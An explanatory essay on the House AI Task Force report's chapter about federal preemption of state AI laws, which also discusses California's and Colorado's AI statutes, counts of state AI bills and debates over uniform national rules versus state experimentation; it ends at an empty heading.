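# The House AI Task Force Report's Chapter on Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

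## The task force, the two state laws and the meaning of preemption

In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all pass laws on artificial intelligence. When a federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law overrides it, which is called preemption. In December 2024 the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of members of the House of Representatives, published a long report on AI policy. Its chapter "Federal Preemption of State Law" (pages 23 to 30) discusses whether Congress should override state AI laws. The chapter takes no side and recommends only that Congress commission a study.

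### The task force

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force on February 20, 2024. Each appointed twelve members from relevant House committees, so neither party had a majority (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who described himself as "a recovering Computer Science major", as co-chair. Seven of the 24 members, including Obernolte and Lieu, came from California and one came from Colorado, the two states whose AI bills drew the most attention that year.

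Johnson and Jeffries wanted principles, recommendations and policy proposals that both parties could support. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* explained at the time that the group would write a report, not legislation. The report came out on December 17, 2024. According to Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, it has 253 pages and 15 chapters, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. In their opening letter, the co-chairs of the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024) submitted it to the two leaders who had appointed them. The report has no legal force, so a member of Congress who wanted to enact a recommendation still had to write it into a bill and get it through both chambers.

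### California's SB 1047

While the task force was working, legislators in California and Colorado passed AI bills. The chapter names neither bill, but the 2024 argument about preemption was largely about these two.

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, at the end of August 2024. It addressed the risk that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) might help cause a catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company that trained an existing covered model further also produced a covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts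 but not the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation.

The bill's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

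Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could request the full one.

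Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm. It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care in implementing safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. It had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

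The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a repeat. Other provisions protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

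Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of model size to decide what to regulate. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of large models, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

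The bill's text supports the point about small models. Because the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum, a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law unless it was derived from a covered one. The complaint about basic functions seems weaker. A developer's duties would have applied to the model as a whole and concerned catastrophes, and the bill set no rules for how a model should perform ordinary tasks such as drafting an email.

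Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that the matter should be left to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it was based on evidence. The legislators had included a section in SB 1047 under which the law would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, though this added little legally because federal law would have prevailed anyway.

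### Colorado's SB 24-205

Colorado's bill was introduced on April 10, 2024, and passed the legislature on May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it into law on May 17. He had reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Its duties were originally due to start on February 1, 2026.

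The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics include age, race, sex, disability, religion and limited proficiency in English. Because the definition covers impact as well as treatment, a company's use of AI could qualify as discrimination without any intent to discriminate. The definition excludes running a system solely to test it for bias, or solely to widen a company's pool of applicants and increase diversity.

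A "consequential decision" is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI system of any size is "high-risk" if it makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making one. Spreadsheets and spam filters are normally exempt, but they lose the exemption if they are used as a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

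The act divides its duties between developers, who make or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, the businesses that use high-risk ones. Both must take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. For example, a software firm that sells a program for scoring rental applications to a Denver landlord with 200 employees is a developer. It must give the landlord a description of the program's intended uses and known limits, a summary of the kinds of data used to train it, and an explanation of how the firm tested it for discrimination. If the firm learns that the program has probably discriminated against applicants, it has 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other known customers.

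The landlord, as deployer, must have a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. Before deciding, it must tell each applicant that an AI system will play a substantial part in the decision. If it turns an applicant down because of the score, it must give the main reasons, including what type of data the program processed and where the data came from. It must also let the applicant correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. A landlord with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the assessment on certain conditions, mainly that it did not train the system on its own data.

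Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the rejected applicant cannot sue under it. Companies that follow the act's procedures are presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general can rebut that presumption. The act also leaves some matters to federal regulators. For example, it does not apply to a high-risk system that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration has approved.

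SB 1047 would have regulated how companies build powerful models, while SB 24-205 regulated how businesses use AI in decisions about people. An inexpensive program for scoring tenants would have been far below California's threshold but squarely within Colorado's law. A frontier model that helped someone design a pathogen would have fallen under California's bill but not Colorado's law, because it would not be making decisions about people's loans or leases. Newsom's veto message criticized SB 1047 for not addressing high-risk settings and critical decisions, which is roughly where Colorado's legislators had started four months earlier.

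The difference matters for preemption because Congress can displace one kind of rule and keep the other. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a later bill from Obernolte would do this by preempting state rules on model development but not on use. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since Colorado also puts duties on developers, and some of the paperwork it requires from them covers training data and testing.

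### What preemption means

Preemption follows from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" regardless of state law. It is common in American regulation, in fields from banking to medical devices. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the Congressional Research Service's legal staff, who advise Congress, finds much the same dispute in all of them. Supporters of preemption want uniform national rules. In the AI debate, they call the alternative a patchwork, meaning differing state rules that apply to the same product or company. Opponents value state experimentation, which means using differing state laws to find out which rules work and what they cost.

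In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it is displacing state law. If Congress enacted the sentence "no state may enforce a law on automated hiring tools", Colorado could no longer apply its act to hiring software, though it could still apply it to lending.

In implied preemption, the statute has no such sentence that covers the case, and a court infers the displacement. It may do so on any of these grounds:

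- Nobody can obey both laws. A federal rule might order chatbot companies to delete conversations after 30 days while a state ordered them to keep the same conversations for a year.
- The state law obstructs a federal purpose. If Congress wanted developers to be free to choose among several safety tests, a state that made one test compulsory would defeat that aim, even though a developer could comply with both laws by choosing that test.
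- Federal law occupies the whole field, so that states may not even add to it. The Supreme Court has held this of nuclear safety regulation.

Preemption depends on what Congress intended, which courts look for first in the words of the statute. They sometimes also apply a presumption against preemption, under which federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. It is hard to say how much this protects a state AI law, because the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently and suggested in 2016 that it does not apply in express preemption cases.

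Congress also cannot fully control the result by drafting a narrow preemption clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car safety rules displaced certain injury claims under state law, even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. Congress can add a savings clause listing the kinds of state law it wants to preserve, but courts must interpret that too.

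Federal law can displace state law through express or implied preemption. How much room the states keep is a separate choice, and most of the political argument has been about that. For example, a federal law might require every company that uses hiring software to test it for bias once a year. If that law is a floor, states may exceed its minimum, and Colorado could require a test every three months. If it is a ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal limit, and Colorado could require no more than one test a year.

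Congress can set a ceiling on state regulation without imposing any requirements of its own. For example, it could bar states from requiring bias tests and not require them itself, which would leave companies with no state or federal duty to run them.

A learning-period moratorium is a temporary ban on state regulation while the federal government gathers information. Congress might, for example, bar states for three years from enforcing their rules on hiring software while a federal agency collects data on how often the software discriminates. After that, the states could enforce their rules again unless Congress had extended the ban or passed its own law.

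## What the chapter says, and why it recommends only a study

In its chapter on preemption, the task force describes floors, ceilings and temporary bans on state regulation. It starts with the law, then covers the policy arguments and a comparison with the internet, and ends with five findings and one recommendation.

### The case for uniform rules and the case for state laws

The task force says preemption makes rules uniform and clear and reduces the burden of compliance. A company that sells hiring software nationwide would follow one set of rules. The task force says state laws offer flexibility, can be suited to each state's population, and give policymakers evidence from experimentation, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025). It also cites states' expertise. State insurance departments, for example, have overseen insurers' premiums for generations,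 and much of what they know still applies when an insurer starts using AI.

The task force qualifies the arguments on both sides, and notes that even the prospect of conflicting state rules can deter investment. In late 2024, a potential investor in a company that scores tenants could read Colorado's act, which was not yet in force, but had to guess what other states would pass before the product earned any money. It is hard to measure how much investment a patchwork of state laws deters, since nobody records the investments people decide against. The same reasoning counts against a long delay in Congress, because companies would also have to guess whether their obligations under state law will survive.

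The task force also concedes that state experiments may be costly or slow. If Colorado's impact assessments caught little discrimination, companies would have paid for several years of them before anyone could show it. If the assessments worked well, tenants and job applicants in other states would have gone without them in the meantime.

Supporters of preemption often compare AI to the internet. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a podcast about the report that American companies came to dominate the internet because Congress treated it as a national market in the 1990s (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report*, 2024). One of his examples was Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post, including liability under state law.

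Opponents of preemption can also draw on the internet's history. Congress never passed a general data privacy law, so states wrote their own. For many years these state laws were the only general privacy protection Americans had, though supporters of preemption see them as a warning about patchworks.

The task force warns that learning-period moratoriums, which can look like a compromise because states eventually get their powers back, have sometimes become indefinite. In 1998, for example, Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years while a commission studied the subject, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. States would therefore have reason to doubt that a three-year pause on AI rules would last only three years.

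### Examples from existing law

The task force's example of a floor is HIPAA, the federal law that protects the privacy of medical records. States may protect patients more strictly than HIPAA does. For instance, federal rules normally give a hospital 30 days to answer a patient's request for records, but a state may require an answer in 15.

The chapter's example of a ceiling is the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which prevents states from refusing to recognize a contract just because someone signed it electronically. But this ceiling has large exceptions. Under the U.S. Code, a state may replace the federal rule by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that a national conference of state commissioners approved in 1999. A state may also write its own procedures if they are consistent with the federal act and do not favor a particular technology. It could not, for example, recognize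 only signatures made with one company's encryption software.

That opening makes E-SIGN a poor example of a simple ceiling but perhaps a more useful precedent for AI. Congress could displace state AI laws except those that follow an agreed model. Companies would get fairly uniform rules, and states would still help write and enforce them. This would be harder for AI because the commissioners had already finished their model law on electronic transactions when Congress passed E-SIGN, while AI has no model law that most states accept.

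The third example, COPPA, is about enforcement. This federal law requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, but state attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents. Congress could do the same with AI. For example, it could bar Colorado from writing its own rules on hiring software but still let Colorado's attorney general sue companies that break the federal rules. That would answer the complaint that federal agencies have too few staff to police an industry, but it wouldn't help a state that thought the federal rules were too weak.

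The chapter also covers disputes over state broadband law involving the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but it misstates the FCC's part in the Supreme Court case *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). Missouri had barred its cities from selling telecommunications services. A federal statute authorized the preemption of state laws that stop "any entity" from providing such services, and the cities wanted the FCC to use it against Missouri. The FCC refused and sided with the state, as the Federalist Society recounts in its summary of the case. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Federal Petitioners* then argued against preemption on the FCC's behalf. The Court agreed by eight votes to one.

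About a decade later, the FCC tried to override Tennessee and North Carolina laws that restricted cities from extending their broadband networks to nearby areas. In *State of TN v. FCC* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled against the FCC because Congress had not clearly given it the power to override those restrictions.

The mistake does not undermine the task force's broader point that preemption is legally complicated. If anything, the two cases together strengthen it, since in both, the courts wanted clearer language from Congress. But both cases concerned a state's control over its own cities, where courts are especially reluctant to let federal law intervene, so they are weaker evidence of how a court would treat a state law on private AI companies.

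### Why the definition of AI matters

The task force insists that any preemption statute define AI precisely. It gives the examples of spreadsheets and spellcheckers, which a loose definition could include because both process data and produce suggestions or results.

Suppose Congress barred states from regulating AI and defined AI as "software that makes recommendations from data". A spellchecker recommends corrections, and a spreadsheet can recommend a price. A company could then argue that the law displaced a state rule on how electric utilities calculate their rates, because the utilities do the calculation in spreadsheets. Few members of Congress would have intended that.

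A narrow definition causes the opposite problem. If the statute covered only neural networks, a company that scored tenants with a simpler statistical formula would still have to follow Colorado's act, while a competitor that used a neural network would not, even if both products treated applicants identically.

A preemption statute that frees AI from state regulation also gives companies a reason to say that almost everything they sell is AI. They have the opposite incentive under a law that puts duties on AI, so a definition borrowed from a regulatory bill could work badly in a preemption bill. The task force's report has an appendix on the difficulty of defining AI, but the preemption chapter offers no definition for Congress to use.

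### The findings, the study and the omissions

The five findings mostly restate the discussion. Congress can use preemption for various purposes, and doing so raises complex legal and policy questions. Preemption can leave states some room to act, subject to floors or ceilings. Congress can also preempt some state laws and leave others alone, which the task force calls "multifaceted". The last finding is that preemption needs precise definitions.

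The "multifaceted" finding probably matters most for legislation, because it means members do not have to be for or against preemption as a whole. Congress could, for example, set a ceiling for one industry and a floor for another.

The chapter recommends that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws and regulations that affect the development and use of AI systems across sectors. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the recommendation in much the same way.

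Such a study would be useful because many laws that affect AI do not mention it, including laws on employment discrimination, insurance and medical devices. Without an inventory of them, Congress could displace a state law it had not considered, or pass a federal rule that duplicated an existing one. But a survey of laws would not by itself show how much companies spend on compliance, or how many people the laws protect from harm. Supporters and opponents of preemption disagree most about those facts.

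In the chapter, the task force does not estimate what differing state laws cost, rank the forms of preemption, or propose statutory text. It also does not discuss any particular state AI law, even Colorado's, so readers get a good list of considerations but no example of how to apply them. The task force could have asked which of the Colorado act's duties conflicted with federal law, or which ones another state might plausibly contradict, without judging whether the act was a good one.

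### How readers took it

The best-known criticism came from Thierer, who had testified before the task force in favor of preemption. In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, he praised the report's flexible, incremental approach but wrote that it "completely punts" on the growing patchwork of state and local rules, which he considered the biggest question it left open. He was blunter on the podcast, where he called it "chickening out" to recommend a study.

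Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, also favored national rules but was much happier with the chapter. He read it as highlighting the benefits of replacing the patchwork with a single national framework. The chapter does list those benefits, but it also lists the benefits of state laws, which Castro left out of his summary. Thierer's description of where the task force ended up is more accurate.

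Some people who wanted stronger regulation were also dissatisfied. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, called for a strong federal floor and for Congress to support state efforts. She complained that the report favored a patchwork, meaning that it treated each kind of harm separately. The task force did not commit to her approach or to Thierer's, which was for Congress to restrain the states.

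### Whether the task force avoided the question

The task force was cautious partly because, throughout the report, it prefers to regulate AI in small steps and sector by sector, through the agencies that already oversee each industry. In The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025), Obernolte argued that the rules should depend on how people use AI, because the same AI might be unacceptably risky in a medical device and harmless in a video game.

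If that is right, a single answer on preemption would be strange. The federal government already regulates medical devices, while states do most of the regulating of insurance, so Congress might sensibly displace state AI rules for medical devices and keep them for insurance. To decide, it would need to know what laws each sector already has, which the recommended study would cover. Thierer's criticism is also somewhat at odds with his praise of the report for avoiding "one-size-fits-all" solutions, since a broad ceiling on state AI laws would be such a solution.

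A good reply to this is that a sector-by-sector policy may need a broad decision about the states in order to work. If Congress regulates sector by sector while states pass laws that cover every sector, companies will live under the kind of broad regulation that the task force rejected at the federal level. Colorado's act, for example, covers many sectors at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, came close to making this argument. He admired the report but said that much remained to be done about a "growing thicket of state laws" that he thought contrary to its approach.

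## National uniformity against state experimentation

Supporters and opponents of preemption disagree about who should make the rules for AI. They also disagree about two factual questions: how much differing state laws burden companies, and whether states learn anything from passing them.

### The case for uniform national rules

Obernolte argues on market grounds that the federal government should mostly regulate AI, which he calls "very clearly an interstate commerce issue". A company that puts a chatbot online offers it in every state at once. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) quotes him as saying that 50 different sets of state rules would be "an enormous barrier to entry for innovation". Such a barrier hurts newcomers most, since a large company can pay lawyers to follow 50 legislatures and a startup with eight employees probably can't.

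Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Thierer also argue that SB 1047 would have let California govern AI development across the country, because many of the leading developers are there. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells access to it everywhere. It could not realistically train a second version for Texas, so Texans would have used a model made under rules they had not voted on.

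Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that if companies everywhere have to follow the strictest large state's rules, state experimentation also fails, because no other state can find out what happens under lighter ones.

This argument seems better than the patchwork argument, but the two are hard to combine. If every developer follows California's rules, they have one set of rules instead of fifty, and the objection is that the wrong legislature wrote them. The patchwork complaint better fits laws on the use of AI, where a company's duties depend on where its customers live.

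Frazier and Thierer's argument about startups and open-source developers also applies better to some laws than others. SB 1047 would have covered only developers with very large training budgets. The argument is much stronger against Colorado's act, which imposed duties on ordinary businesses that used scoring software. Frazier and Thierer also object to terms such as "reasonable care", which courts in different states could interpret differently.

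Governor Polis made much the same case against the bill he was signing. In his 2024 signing letter he warned that a patchwork of state laws would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", and he asked Congress for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would preempt it. According to Thierer, Polis later endorsed a moratorium on state AI laws. Thierer also quoted two other Democratic governors, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, who worried about differing state rules. With no federal rules in place, Hochul still signed a frontier model law about three months after Thierer's testimony.

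### The case for state authority

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) responded to the task force's report by calling states "laboratories of democracy", especially on technology. In his statement, which Iyer and Hendrix collected, he conceded that state laws may be imperfect. But he wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could build on, and warned that overbroad preemption would "calcify" policy. His worry makes sense because Congress rarely revises its technology laws, while most state legislatures meet every year and can fix mistakes fairly quickly.

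The laboratory metaphor goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Frazier and Thierer deny that this condition holds for frontier models. It holds better for Colorado's act. If the act's rules on tenant scoring had worked badly, they would have hurt Colorado landlords and the firms that sold them software, but would hardly have affected a landlord in Ohio.

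Fazlullah of Common Sense Media wanted a federal floor alongside state efforts. To support this, she wrote that lawmakers had waited to regulate social media and left users unprotected. A floor would protect people in states that pass nothing, while other states could deal with harms that Congress had missed. But it would do little for Obernolte's startup, which would still have to check every state's rules above the minimum.

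Frazier and Thierer report that state lawmakers also justify acting by citing "the probability of congressional inaction". Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, attribute the states' leading role to the lack of concerted federal action. Frazier and Thierer reply that the Constitution gives Congress the lead on interstate commerce, even if that delays substantive rules.

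The strength of that reply depends largely on how well existing law covers AI. Thierer told the subcommittee that states can use their general consumer protection and discrimination laws against harmful uses of AI, so a delay would not leave people defenseless. Venzke and Fazlullah think AI causes harms that those laws don't adequately prevent, which would make waiting much more harmful.

### How large the patchwork is

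Most state AI bills never become law, and many that pass impose no requirements on AI companies, but people who describe a patchwork of state laws often count bills. Frazier and Thierer counted 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, puts the 2026 total above 1,500, in 45 states.

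State legislators introduced 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and had enacted 136 of them by November 21, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. That is 12 percent, though MultiState prints 10 percent. The number introduced is somewhat inflated because New York legislators often file the same bill in both chambers and MultiState counts both.

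Of the 136 laws, 110 put no specific duties on private developers or deployers. Many of these dealt with deepfakes, and others covered only the government's own use of AI or took steps such as setting up a study committee. The remaining 26, about 2 percent of the bills introduced, bind private companies, though mostly in narrow areas. One requires food delivery platforms in California to let customers reach a human. Only four put broad duties on developers. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives slightly higher totals for the full year, with 144 laws, 28 of which bind private companies.

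*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, uses MultiState's 2025 numbers and adds a count of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 33 (12 percent) regulate developers, deployers or both, and they come from only 12 states. This percentage is easy to confuse with the share of 2025 bills that became law, which is also 12 percent.

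The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. Hayden's 276 include 43 budget laws, some of which only fund university programs or wildfire forecasting. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 state laws from the same three years, in 14 states, that directly or indirectly affect private developers and deployers. Both counts are far below the thousand or more bills that people cite. The pace did not pick up in the first half of 2026. States enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

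Hayden concludes that states are moving toward a consensus. The counts are good evidence against the claim by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that fifty states were going in fifty directions. They are weaker evidence of consensus, because two states can share a concern and still write different rules. One law can also matter more than fifty others if it binds every leading developer.

California and Colorado have rules starting on January 1, 2027, that can treat the same practice differently. Suppose a large landlord with buildings in Los Angeles and Denver uses a program to score applicants, and a trained employee weighs each score with the rest of the application before deciding. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, California's rules apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, so they probably don't cover the Los Angeles applications.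 The Denver applications are probably covered, because Colorado's law applies if the score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

If the employee approved whatever the program recommended, both states' rules would apply. In California, the landlord would have to give the applicant a detailed notice by the time it collected their information, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. Colorado would accept a prominent public notice at first but require an explanation after a rejection.

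These duties differ but do not conflict, so the landlord could probably design one process that satisfied both states. Much of the work would be determining which definitions applied to each building. A small landlord might have less to do because California exempts businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds, though Colorado has no exemption based on size.

Chatbot laws are a better example of states following one another. Fourteen Republican- and Democratic-led states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, and Babwah Brennen finds that most built on California's and New York's 2025 laws. The new laws generally require warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm, but they differ on matters such as age verification. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* covers a think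 tank's argument that such inconsistencies make compliance harder and may not make children safer.

Frazier and Thierer mention a group of lawmakers from more than 45 states who were trying to write a uniform law on AI discrimination. They treat this effort as a threat because they dislike the law, but it is also evidence against the idea that states, left alone, will each invent their own rules.

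### What the patchwork costs

There is much less evidence on cost. Frazier and Thierer give no figure, but they quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a Senate committee in May 2025 that he found it "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation. Altman knows his company's business well, but he was making a prediction and had an interest in the outcome. Thierer's testimony also cites two essays by Will Rinehart on what AI legislation might cost. Both appeared before either Colorado's act or California's frontier model law had taken effect, so they could only be forecasts.

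Colorado's 2024 act could have supplied measurements of its effects, but it never applied to anyone. In October 2026, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the state had not quantified what its replacement rules would cost businesses, and asked it to publish an analysis. That seems reasonable, though regulators would also need an estimate of how many people the rules protect to judge whether the cost was worthwhile.

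Companies have certainly incurred some costs. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) mentions companies that had been building compliance programs around the act's impact assessment requirements, which Colorado then repealed. Those costs came from a law that kept changing, not from differences between state laws. A single federal law would not prevent them if Congress or an agency kept rewriting the rules.

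### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to study frontier models. In their June 2025 report, they favored transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it applies national standards, international standards, and industry best practices. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and report critical safety incidents. Wiener left out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its shutdown requirement, and its annual outside audits.

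Despite Newsom's objection to regulating by size, SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The biggest change was in how much the law required of those companies.

A legislator and a governor did learn something here, by taking criticism and expert advice seriously and producing a law they could both accept. But people usually call states laboratories because their laws produce results to learn from, and SB 1047 produced none because it never took effect. Members of Congress could have learned as much from a failed federal bill.

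New York's RAISE Act is better evidence of convergence. The version that Frazier and Thierer criticized in May 2025 required annual third-party inspections, and they predicted that developers would soon need different auditors in different states. The bill text that Hayden describes would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California normally gives them 15 days, so a developer that reports within 72 hours can usually meet both deadlines.

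New York could not have been copying a proven success, because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* takes a much less favorable view of this kind of copying, describing it as the spread of bad ideas from state to state. States would end up with similar laws whether they were learning from each other or spreading bad ideas. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether states keep the provisions that work and drop the others, and it is too early to know that for laws on frontier models.

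The convergence is also incomplete. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring yearly third-party audits in a bill that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that California has passed a law to certify independent organizations that verify companies' safety claims. If Illinois's auditors and California's verifiers apply different tests, Frazier and Thierer's prediction will look much more accurate than it did when Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

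### Colorado's law after 2024

Colorado legislators tried to amend their act in 2025 and failed. Polis called a special session that August, but legislators could agree only to move the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A working group he set up proposed a narrower law in March 2026.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. It argued, among other things, that the discrimination provisions would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. It also invoked the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

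The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27.

Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, after it passed both chambers by large majorities. It drops the earlier law's requirements that a Denver landlord who uses software to score tenants run a risk management program, complete an annual impact assessment, and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The landlord must still give notice that it uses the software. If the software materially influences a rejection, the landlord has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant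 can correct wrong data and ask for human review, which the landlord must provide where commercially reasonable.

Lawyers disagree about how far the new law reaches. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) emphasizes the routine tools it excludes. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) points out that the law covers more kinds of technology in one respect, because software no longer has to make inferences to be covered. A program that only checked whether an applicant's income fell within an acceptable range could be covered. Both descriptions seem fair, since the law requires less of companies but may apply to simpler software.

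PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a refinement, which is roughly right about individual rights but much less so about discrimination. A rejected tenant can find out why the landlord turned her down, but the new law requires no one to check whether the software rejects disabled applicants more often than others. For a discrimination claim, she would have to rely on the state's general discrimination laws, under which a court can now divide liability between the landlord and the software firm according to fault.

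Colorado's legislators were responding to predicted costs, a lawsuit and pressure from the Trump administration. They had no results from the act because it had never taken effect. The experiment therefore never showed whether impact assessments would catch discrimination, which would have been its most useful finding.

Other states seem to have learned from Colorado's difficulties. None enacted a similar discrimination law in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) describes a shift from broad frameworks like Colorado's toward narrower disclosure rules. The lesson was mostly about what legislators could pass and defend, but if the original act was a mistake, other states avoided repeating it without help from Congress.

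Businesses have had to plan for three successive starting dates. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for the new law in August 2026 and revised them on October 6. The revised draft kept the starting date of January 1, 2027, less than three months away. At the hearing stage later in October, Crenshaw asked for at least a year between the final rules and the date companies must comply with them, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

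Even then, enforcement may have to wait. The April court order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and it protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline for that request at June 11, 2026, while Squire Patton Boggs described a deadline that could run from the adoption of final rules. Enforcement was still suspended in early October, according to Mills. If the court has not ruled by January, the attorney general will not be able to act against a landlord that violates the new law.

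## Whether preemption should be a pause, a ceiling or a floor

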